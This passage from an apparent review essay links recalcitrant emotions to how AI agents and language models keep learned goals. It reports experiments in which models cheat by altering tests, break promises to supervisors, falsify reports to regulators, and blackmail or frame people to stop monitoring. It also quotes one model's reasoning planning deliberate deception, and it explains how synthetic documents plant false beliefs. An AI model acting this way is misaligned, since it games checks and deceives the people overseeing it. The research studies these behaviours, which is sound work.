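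But the perceptual theory understates what is wrong with Jane's fear. As Grzankowski points out, there is nothing wrong with seeing an illusion one knows about, whereas Jane ought either to stop being afraid or to change her mind about Fido. Brady (2009), in *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions*, traces the difference to attention. Fear keeps Jane alert for signs of danger, which inclines her to accept a view of Fido that she has already rejected. A familiar illusion doesn't hold people's attention in this way. In *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, Benbaji instead compares recalcitrant emotion to weakness of will. A weak-willed person acts for one reason while recognising a better one, and Jane's fear likewise responds to the worse reason.

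Experiments on learned fear also count against the comparison with illusions. Volunteers usually became calmer when told that the shocks were over, whereas the lines in the illusion still look unequal to people who have been told they are equal. If fear is encapsulated, some information can still affect it.

### Alief and the Perruchet effect

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler coined the word "alief" in 2008 for a state that might explain these conflicts. Her best-known example is a visitor on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon who believes the glass will hold but trembles and wants to get off. An alief is an automatic cluster of an impression (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge (get off). It responds to how things seem, so it can persist when the person knows they are otherwise. Gendler also applied the idea to Rozin's experiment with the cyanide label.

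In *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, Pendoley (2023) doubts that such cases call for a new kind of mental state. Gendler assumes that a real belief must be consistent with a person's other beliefs. Pendoley replies that beliefs ought to be consistent but are still beliefs when they aren't, just as blurred vision is still vision. Calling the visitor's fear an alief also doesn't let us predict which facts would calm it or how quickly.

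The Perruchet effect is more direct evidence that responses and beliefs can follow different rules. In 1985 the psychologist Pierre Perruchet played people a tone and, on a random half of trials, followed it with a puff of air to the eye. After several puffs in a row, people expected a puff less strongly, apparently because they thought a trial without one was due, yet they were more likely to blink at the tone. After several trials without a puff, they expected a puff more strongly but were less likely to blink.

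The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the blinks but not the expectations. With the learning rate of 0.3 used earlier, a tone's value would rise from 0.5 to 0.83 after three puffs in a row, or fall from 0.5 to 0.17 after three trials without one. If one belief controlled both blinks and expectations, they should rise and fall together. But recent puffs might make people readier to blink at anything, whatever they had learned about the tone. Experimenters can test this by giving some of the puffs without the tone.

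Even if the effect does reveal two kinds of learning, it isn't a case of recalcitrance, because the blinks didn't persist despite a fact that people had accepted. The blinks followed recent events and conflicted with a mistaken expectation. People thought that a run made the next puff less likely, but the chance of a puff was one half on every trial.

### How an emotion starts and why it lasts

In the iCog post, Majeed hypothesizes that an emotion is recalcitrant to the extent that it is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that relevant beliefs can't affect it. This nearly restates the problem, since a recalcitrant emotion is by definition one that persists despite a contrary belief. The hypothesis can explain recalcitrance only if there is a separate way to tell which emotions are impenetrable.

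Majeed cites a 2012 experiment by McRae and colleagues, which compared emotions triggered by something people perceived with emotions triggered by how they interpreted an event. People were better at reducing the second kind by reinterpreting the situation. This suggests that how an emotion starts affects how easily thinking can change it, though Majeed calls the evidence far from conclusive. The experiment also tested deliberate reinterpretation, which differs from accepting a fact about a situation.

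In a separate paper, *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, Majeed argues that philosophers have confused groundless emotions, which don't rest on a judgement about their object, with emotions that conflict with a judgement. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described a fast route in the brain that can trigger fear before a person consciously sees the threat, and a slower route through the cortex. The fast route could make someone jump at a shape in the grass before they have judged anything about it, so their fear would be groundless without conflicting with any judgement.

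Jane's fear could also rest on one judgement and conflict with another, if she unconsciously judges that Fido is dangerous while consciously judging that he is harmless. So evidence that the brain can produce fear without judgement doesn't establish why fear persists once someone has judged that there is no danger. The fast route can explain why Jane flinches when Fido runs in, but she is still afraid ten minutes later, after the slower route has had plenty of time to work.

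Mitchell's *Affective Persistence and the Normative Phenomenology of Emotion* tries to explain persistence by what emotions feel like. Someone indignant at rude behaviour feels that it should not be happening, while someone who calmly judges it rude need not feel this. Mitchell argues that this sense of the world making a demand helps to explain why emotions outlast contrary judgements. The account fits how someone who does not believe in ghosts might feel alone in a creaking house, but it is less clear why that feeling should survive the disbelief.

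### Beliefs that persist after correction

Pendoley disputes the link between recalcitrance and encapsulation. Most emotions change when beliefs change. A student who thinks she has failed an exam stops being afraid when she learns that she passed, and a man who thinks his car has been stolen usually stops being angry when he finds it where he left it. A few recalcitrant emotions therefore can't show that emotion in general is encapsulated, or closed to belief.

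Beliefs can also persist after correction. In 1994 Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of invented news reports about a warehouse fire. One report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and a later one corrected this. More than 90 per cent of participants remembered the correction and said they accepted it, yet 90 per cent still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire.

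They may not have noticed the inconsistency, as Pendoley acknowledges. The correction also left the fire unexplained, so people may have gone back to the only explanation they had. Pendoley therefore turns to a 1975 experiment by Batson, in which people read a fake article reporting proof that the writers of the New Testament knew Jesus was not the son of God. Some participants who believed in Jesus's divinity said they accepted the article, yet came to believe in his divinity more strongly. Other researchers have often failed to find this "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief. But a belief only has to survive contrary evidence to count as stubborn, and there is better support for beliefs surviving than for their growing stronger. People reliably rate evidence as stronger when it agrees with what they already think.

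Sacco (2025), in *Recalcitrant Emotions and the Two 'Dogmas of Rationalism'*, similarly defends the judgement theory by arguing that its critics expect people to be more consistent than they are. Grzankowski (2017), in *The real trouble with recalcitrant emotions*, raises a different objection to the theory, that its supporters can explain the conflict only by supposing that people are widely unaware of their own judgements.

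If Pendoley is right, a fear can persist without any barrier between emotion and belief. A defender of the original argument could reply that the barrier lies within belief, because people store beliefs in separate groups and don't compare them all. This reply keeps the connection between persistence and a divided mind, but it makes a unified AI harder to imagine, since any system that stores a lot of information might fail to compare all of it.

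Grzankowski's own account of what is wrong with Jane doesn't depend on how her mind is organised. Her fear is fitting only if Fido is dangerous, and her judgement is true only if he isn't, so either her fear is unfitting or her judgement is false. This account is compatible with most theories of emotion, but not with the perceptual theory, because faulty eyesight is a malfunction rather than an unfitting attitude. It is compatible with the judgement theory, but supporters of that theory still have to explain Jane's contradictory judgements. Grzankowski concludes that recalcitrance counts against these two theories but can't be used to decide among the others. For the same reason, recalcitrant emotions alone don't show that people's minds contain encapsulated processes.

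Most of this debate also relies on a narrow range of examples. *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a call for papers from Synthese (deadline January 2027), notes that philosophers have mainly discussed fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. It asks whether emotions such as gratitude, relief or boredom resist judgement less.

### Whether a capable AI would remove its divisions

Omohundro's argument that AI will become increasingly rational begins with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ever being better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such flaws. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would have reason to remove even flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. He adds that irrational behaviour often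 comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational on their own, which fairly describes a divided mind.

The talk includes an important condition. A system has reason to remove all its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, shows how expensive full rationality would be. Suppose a system must plan N moves ahead, with A possible actions and S possible observations at each move. A straightforward calculation of the best action takes roughly

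N × S^N × A^N steps.

The computation takes 10²¹ steps with ten moves, ten actions and ten observations. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years.

Any real system must therefore take shortcuts. Omohundro expects the best design for a system with very little computing power to be a set of fixed responses to particular situations. With more power, the best designs would add simple learning, then memory of particular events, then deliberation, and eventually self-improvement. In Edge's *Humans*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths (not the philosopher of emotion) uses the term "resource rationality" for the study of how agents with limited computing power should think and act.

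One shortcut is to rely on cached values, even though they may contradict the system's beliefs until the system updates them. Checking every cached value against every new fact could use up the time that caching saved. Bostrom likewise sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs. An agent that never meets anyone who would exploit an inconsistency may do better to save the effort of removing it.

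This is a better justification for a delay than for a lifelong phobia. If the same stored value keeps causing trouble, a system that can easily correct it will benefit from doing so. Jane would benefit too, but she can't reset her fear by deciding to. An AI could do better only if it could change its own stored values, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that ability.

A 2019 forum post, *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, questions whether more capable systems become more rational. A program that learns to classify pictures could get a perfect score by altering the test to contain only one kind of picture. According to the post, ordinary learning algorithms don't seem to try this even when they can. The author suspects that rationality is largely a matter of design, so a system could become much more capable and still have some of its original flaws.

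In a reply to the post, a reader imagines an otherwise rational agent whose designers made it permanently certain that 51 is a prime number (it equals 3 × 17). The agent could never correct this belief, but if it built a successor, it would have no reason to make the certainty permanent, since it would expect any intelligent system to work out whether 51 is prime. The successor could then discover the mistake. On this view, a system that can't remove a division in its own mind may still design a replacement without it.

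Human behaviour gives some reason to doubt Omohundro's prediction. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that Omohundro supports his view by citing people's desire for self-improvement, which many people lack. To discount those people, one must assume either that AI systems will have different motives from theirs or that such people would develop Omohundro's drives if they became superintelligent. Anyone who dismisses the evidence of recalcitrance in humans because they expect AI to be more unified makes a similar assumption.

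### A goal that no fact contradicts

If a future AI became fully unified, so that whatever it knew was available wherever it could matter, it would have no recalcitrant fears or desires. Its goals might persist, however, because many goals don't conflict with any fact.

Grzankowski's account of conflict also applies to desires. He imagines someone who wants to tear up a first edition of *Crime and Punishment* and sell it page by page for a large profit, but who believes that doing so would not be desirable. If desires are fitting only when their objects are desirable, this person must be wrong about something. As with wanting a cigarette, the desire conflicts with the person's judgement about what is desirable, not with any plain fact about the sale.

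Bostrom describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If it learned that a beach had washed away, it would change its plans, but no fact about the sand would show that counting it was a mistake. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. He may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be excellent at predicting events and choosing means to his ends.

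The table compares these goals with motives discussed earlier, assuming that Jane's fear depends on Fido's being dangerous.

| Motive | What the agent learns | In a divided mind | In a unified mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting Megamotors shares in order to make money | The price is about to crash | Usually ends | Ends |
| Fearing Fido | Fido is harmless | May persist, in conflict with belief | Ends |
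| Wanting to turn on taps for its own sake | The water is off | Persists without conflict | Persists without conflict |
| Wanting to count sand for its own sake | Nobody will use the total | Persists without conflict | Persists without conflict |

Unifying a mind can therefore remove Jane's kind of persistence without affecting the desire to turn on taps. It might even make a final goal more secure. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An agent that wants to count sand would therefore have reason to build that goal into a successor, whereas the agent that wrongly thinks 51 is prime has no reason to pass on its mistake.

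Omohundro and Bostrom allow some exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust its promises, or delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than its likely value justifies. It might also have a goal about what its own goals should be. In each case the agent changes its goals because the change serves what it already wants, not because it has learned that a goal is wrong.

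The human evidence on intrinsic likings is therefore harder to set aside than the evidence on phobias. The Leuven students' likings, for instance, lasted after the pairings ended and didn't contradict anything the students had accepted. Explaining why such a liking lasts doesn't require a divided mind, so a more unified mind might keep it too.

Some philosophers would object that there are facts about what is worth wanting, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them. If it concluded that counting sand was worthless, its goal would conflict with its beliefs after all. Bostrom replies that an agent could be extremely good at achieving its goals and still lack the ability to grasp such facts or be motivated by them. Even an agent that understood them would give up counting sand only if its goals depended on its beliefs about what is worthwhile.

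## Trial-and-error learning agents when rewards change

Bostrom's sand-counting AI is imaginary, but researchers have trained many AI systems with rewards and then changed what earns the reward. The simplest of these systems learn only from the results of their own actions.

### What reward leaves behind

A trial-and-error learning agent typically learns a policy, which gives each available action a probability, and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose an agent playing a card game estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, then raises the estimate to 54 per cent after picking up a certain card. The learning algorithm treats the four-point increase as a prediction error and makes the agent slightly more likely to pick up that card next time.

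Both parts work like the cached values described earlier, and the agent has no separate store of facts that could correct them.

A planning agent has a model that predicts what each action leads to and a reward function that scores the results. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared planning agents with trial-and-error agents on a grid with two exits, worth 4 points and 2 points. Once the agents had learned to head for the first exit, the researchers cut its reward to 1. They then let the agents practise only in a small area around that exit, and the agents could not leave this area without ending the round. This procedure is much like the outcome devaluation test with rats.

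An agent without a model kept heading for the first exit from everywhere on the grid. A simple planner, which used its model to recalculate the value of randomly chosen squares, switched to the second exit. Another planner also had a model but recalculated only the value of the square it was on, so the change never reached the rest of the grid and the planner mostly moved back and forth. Two larger systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed to adapt. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) explains that the Dreamer systems use their model to train a policy, then act on that policy without comparing plans.

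Correcting an agent's model can change what the agent does without changing what it is trying to achieve. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a method that, when a robot's surroundings change, updates only the part of the model that predicts how things move and freezes the part that predicts reward. The robot can then find new ways to do the same job. The researchers chose to freeze the reward predictor, so their work doesn't show that reward functions resist change. In Wan's experiment, the planner's estimate of the reward changed only because the planner had collected the smaller reward itself.

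### Learning the wrong goal in CoinRun

An agent can also learn a goal that differs from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

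The reward had not changed. During training, running to the end of the level and reaching the coin had always earned the same points, so the reward did not distinguish the two goals. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could find coins anywhere if the coins in training had been scattered across the last fifth of each level.

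The agent's value estimate and its policy for choosing actions reflected different wrong goals. The value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the place with the highest estimated value.

In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. The agent resembles Hubin's woman who comes to want to turn on taps for its own sake. But she knows the water is off, whereas nothing in the experiment shows that the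 agent had registered that the extra keys were useless.

Preferences learned this way can survive training on a new goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them to find a different one. Afterwards, the agents still tended to favour objects that shared features with the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. This is probably partly because the mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so the agents never had the chance to learn that the old object no longer gave a reward.

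### A card that became good again

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, could study such a change in detail because they could undo it. Their agent, SpireZero, plays *Slay the Spire 2*, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of monsters. It learned entirely from its own games, mainly from whether it won, and now wins 73 per cent of games at the highest difficulty.

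While SpireZero was still training, the game's developers released an update that changed 57 cards, among many other things. The win rate of the copy of the agent that played the Ironclad character fell by 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues reversed the changes one at a time and traced almost all of the drop to one card, *Forgotten Ritual*. Before the update, using the card always gave the player energy, which is needed to play other cards. Afterward, it gave energy only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn.

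Within three to five hours of further training, the agent was winning as often as before, partly by giving up the card. The researchers then restored the card's original rule.

| Stage | How often the agent took the card |
|---|---|
| Before the update | Three of every four times it was offered |
| After about 35 million decisions under the new rule | Half as often, and soon never |
| When the old rule returned | None of 156 offers |
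| During roughly the next 200 million decisions of training | Still not at all |
| After 400 to 500 million decisions | About half as often as at first |

The agent therefore took more than ten times as long to rediscover the card as to abandon it. The recovery began when the game itself put a copy into the agent's hand during a few fights.

### Why the agent did not find out

A trial-and-error learning agent learns about a card from what happens when it has the card. If it never takes the card, it has no outcome to compare with its prediction, so there is no prediction error.

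This explains why the agent lost the preference much faster than it regained it. At first the agent took the card three times out of four, so 1,000 offers gave it about 750 chances to discover that the card had become worse. If its probability of taking the card then fell to 1 in 10,000, the next 1,000 offers would give it, on average, only 0.1 chances to discover that the card had improved. The copies that the game dealt directly into its hand let the agent experience the card without choosing it.

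Wang and colleagues compare this to the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) proposed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change. Learners discover that they have overrated an option because they keep choosing it, but they avoid options they underrate and so don't discover the mistake. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who still choose an underrated option, but less often.

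The restored card is only one case, but a later update that strengthened 12 of another character's cards fits the same explanation. After 300 million decisions, the agent still almost never took eight of them. A network that had already made 3.5 billion decisions adapted to the first update as quickly as a fresh copy, so long training had not simply made it unable to learn.

In a related experiment, supplying the missing experience helped. SpireZero had hardly ever chosen certain cards that are useful only in combination. In half of its training games, the researchers made it take every card from one such family, but did not let it learn directly from those forced choices. In the other games, it then began to choose the cards on its own. It started with one that works alone, then added a card that needs the first, and finally a card that needs both.

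An option can become more attractive to an agent that has never tried it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that could switch to a hammer when their default tool failed, in tasks governed by nine rules. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of these rules during reward training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules that switching after a failure earns reward. SpireZero's network gives each card's name its own entry in a lookup table, which may be why success with other cards did not make this one attractive again.

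### How replaying old experience preserves a habit

SpireZero learns from each batch of decisions once and then discards it. Many other agents use replay, storing old experiences and continuing to train on them. Replay can preserve a disposition even when the agent sees plenty of evidence against it.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) studied agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, such as an assistant that might have to decide whether to send a confidential document someone urgently wants. In their theory, copies of an agent multiply only if they choose the action their environment rewards. They also trained small neural networks to predict which action would earn a reward and to act in proportion to those predictions.

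The networks first spent 20,000 rounds in a simulated human environment. In 60 of its 144 situations, this environment never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks then spent 3,000 rounds in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. By then they had encountered each situation about 139 times under the old rewards and 21 times under the new ones. A network that replayed its whole history broke the rule only 12 per cent of the time in those 60 situations. Networks that trained only on the latest experience were breaking it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four exposures to each situation.

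Replay works because old experiences keep correcting the network whenever it drifts further towards breaking the rule. At the end of the second phase, only about 21 of every 160 stored experiences of a situation favoured breaking it. In a longer experiment, Brennan and colleagues measured how many exposures to the new rewards a network needed before it broke the rule half the time.

| Earlier exposures per situation | With full replay | Without replay |
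|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 139 | 129 | 1 |
| 1,389 | 1,197 | 1 |

With replay, unlearning the behavior took roughly as much experience as learning it, but the first violation came much sooner. If someone had checked one decision at each exposure, a network with 1,389 earlier exposures would probably have broken the rule within 48 more.

Replay preserves bad conduct as well as good. When Brennan and colleagues reversed the order, 2,000 rounds of rewards for finishing the task still had an effect after 20,000 rounds in the human environment. The network with full replay broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time. Old records also helped keep PlaNet and DreamerV2 from adapting in tests like Wan's. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) got both to adapt by deleting old experiences from the part of the environment that had changed.

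These networks persisted for a different reason than SpireZero did. During training, they received feedback on which action earned the reward even when they had chosen the other one, so avoiding an action did not stop them from getting new evidence about it. They persisted because the old evidence outweighed the new.

### How far this resembles human avoidance

SpireZero's neglect of the card has the same structure as a patient's avoidance of buses or Seligman's avoidance of béarnaise sauce. Forcing the agent to take neglected cards is a little like exposure therapy, since both give the learner an experience it would otherwise avoid.

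But nobody told SpireZero that the card was good again, and without a language model it could not have read an announcement. Its refusals did not conflict with any fact it had accepted, so they were not recalcitrant in the sense that Jane's fear is. The agent was more like a diner who stopped going to a restaurant after several bad meals and hasn't heard about the new chef. Volunteers in the shock experiments, however, were told about the change, which usually calmed them.

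There is also no evidence that the agent had anything like fear of the card. Jane is still afraid when Fido comes to her, whereas SpireZero's preference began to recover once the game dealt it the card.

Animals also seem to recover abandoned behaviour much faster. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) points out that animals keep exploring other options even when the rules are stable. Extinction doesn't erase what they learned, so the old behaviour can return quickly when the reward does. SpireZero may have lost more of its original preference, or just explored too little to discover that the card was worth taking again. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the agent hardly ever encountered the restored card.

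SpireZero's goal also stayed the same. Training rewarded it for winning both before and after the update, and the card was only a means of winning. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right is closer to a learned goal, but that agent also had no way to learn that the coin had earned the points. A direct test would need an agent that can learn such a fact without collecting new rewards, so that researchers could check whether it had accepted the fact before seeing how it acted.

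## Language models whose beliefs about reward are changed

Unlike SpireZero, a language model can read an announcement that rewards have changed. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and picks up many facts from it. Developers then usually train it further with rewards. A program called a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because a model can also learn facts from text, researchers can change what it believes about reward without giving it new rewards, and see whether its behaviour changes.

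### Giving a model a new belief

Researchers count a model as believing a claim if it consistently answers and acts as though the claim were true. Stating the claim in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, usually doesn't produce this consistency. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and kept the most effective. With that prompt, the model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged.

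Synthetic document finetuning works better. It trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Researchers first write several paragraphs about a world where the claim is true. Another language model expands them into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then train the target model to predict this text, the same way it learned most of its facts. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

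To test how firmly the models held their new beliefs, the researchers gave them related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. They also had another model argue against the claims, and told the trained models that they had just learned something false. Beliefs in plausible claims mostly survived, but beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. Unlike the unified reasoner imagined earlier, one model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

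*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training models to treat claims in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the claims when someone kept disagreeing.

### Measuring the pull of reward

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes them by changing models' beliefs about reward. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

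Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on different documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents give both preferences because a model taught only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, which would make the test unclear. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

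The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, because a model might imitate that behaviour. Evidence for this risk comes from *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discussed its tendency to exploit flawed tests, without demonstrating it, could make the model exploit them more or less often.

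To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership, then tried to identify each from its behaviour. The method gave the right answer in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which had learned its assigned preference least well and slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

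### A promise that depended on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The training run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over EU law or the preferences of users or the leadership. When the documents instead set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints, so a general improvement in learning from documents does not fully explain the trend. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

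The researchers also tested the earliest and latest checkpoints on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not complete the coding assignment without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
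| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference is even larger when measured in odds, which Højmark and colleagues use to compare coding styles. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A late checkpoint that broke its promise 87 per cent of the time had odds of about 6.7, and one that broke it 9 per cent of the time had odds of about 0.1. Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint, but by only about 2 for the early one. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

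The late checkpoint sometimes stated the conflict explicitly in its reasoning. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, it recalled that the leadership wanted honesty and then planned to use the forbidden tool anyway, writing, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

These results suggest that the late checkpoint kept or broke its promise largely as a means to reward. It resembles Hubin's investor, who loses interest in the shares but still wants money. New beliefs about what earned reward changed the model's behavior without new rewards, but its pull towards reward apparently remained. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty had little effect by comparison. When the documents also described the grader as rewarding completed tasks, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading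 them.

The experiment doesn't show that the pull towards reward would persist whatever facts the model learned. Learning that the grader now rewards honesty changes how a model can get reward, but gives it no reason to stop wanting it. The leadership's disapproval might be such a reason, but only for a model that cares what the leadership thinks.

Højmark and colleagues also leave open why a model follows the grader. It might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being modified so that it can pursue some other goal. A purely instrumental desire for approval should disappear once the model learns that no grader can affect it any more, but that news need not weaken a desire for approval for its own sake. Researchers could test this by training a model on documents describing the permanent end of its training and grading.

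The evidence for a growing pull comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The early checkpoint broke its promise less after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies partly corrects for such effects, since both were trained on text about honesty.

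Two other models, trained by Redwood Research, provide some independent support. Rewards for passing coding tests had taught them to cheat by changing the tests, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a coding style when the documents described the grader as preferring it than when they described the grader as opposing it. The difference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned changing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

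### A belief that failed to protect a model

Models that learn reward hacking can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can sometimes prevent it by stating in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same protection by giving a model the belief that this was acceptable before reward training began.

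Llama 3.3 70B was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. By the usual measures, the model came to accept this belief. It described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved more of its own examples of cheating.

Jose and Stastny then rewarded the model for passing tests on 103 coding problems. They had deliberately made the tests wrong, so a correct solution could fail while a cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran, could pass. After the model had learned to cheat, they placed it in invented situations where it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor looked for other misconduct.

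Models that had neither the documents nor the special prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment after learning to cheat. Models trained on the documents scored higher, between 0.37 and 0.55. Models that had the special prompt during reward training scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that ordinary text had already taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and that their documents could not override this association. To test whether documents could create a new association, they trained a model on documents connecting reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action is right if it has the best results. After this model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements much more often. But the distinction between creating and overriding associations is rough,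 because the original documents also created a new association between cheating and helpfulness. Jose and Stastny also used only one model and one set of problems, and they suggest that more or better documents might work.

The model may also have held the belief without using it during reward training. The special prompt showed the model the message on every problem, while with the documents the model had to remember it. Jose and Stastny mixed their documents with ordinary web pages and added a tag to each one, following a method designed to stop models from mentioning a new belief everywhere. Højmark and colleagues dropped both steps because their models often failed to use a belief they could state correctly. The model might then resemble Jane, who calls Fido harmless when she is in her kitchen but doubts it when his head is on her knee. This would explain why the documents failed to help,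 but not why they made the misconduct worse.

The experiment tested how reward training affects a model that already holds a certain belief. It did not test whether a new belief can weaken a goal the model has already learned, but it makes that question harder to answer. If a model can pass the usual tests of belief and still learn from rewards as though it believed something else, researchers will struggle to tell when it has fully accepted a fact.

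### Reasons that carried over to new situations

Some training on reasons has had much wider effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In tests based on fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of training.

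| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| Examples of advising people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude advised the person what to do and explained why. Claude's own behaviour improved, even though it never faced a dilemma itself in these examples. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Misconduct stayed at 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

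Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about that statement and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although nothing in the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the statement lasted through later reward training.

This is compatible with the Llama result, because Kutasov and colleagues' later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported what the documents had taught, whereas Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of training on similar documents often disappeared after further training.

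Kutasov and colleagues also attribute Claude's misconduct mainly to gaps in its safety training, not to anything it had been rewarded for. They think that in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, giving it reasons may have filled a gap without weakening any goal that reward had created. The reasons also included moral arguments and examples for Claude to imitate, so Brandt, who excluded evaluative language from his procedure, would not have considered this a test of facts alone.

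### Knowing what to do without doing it

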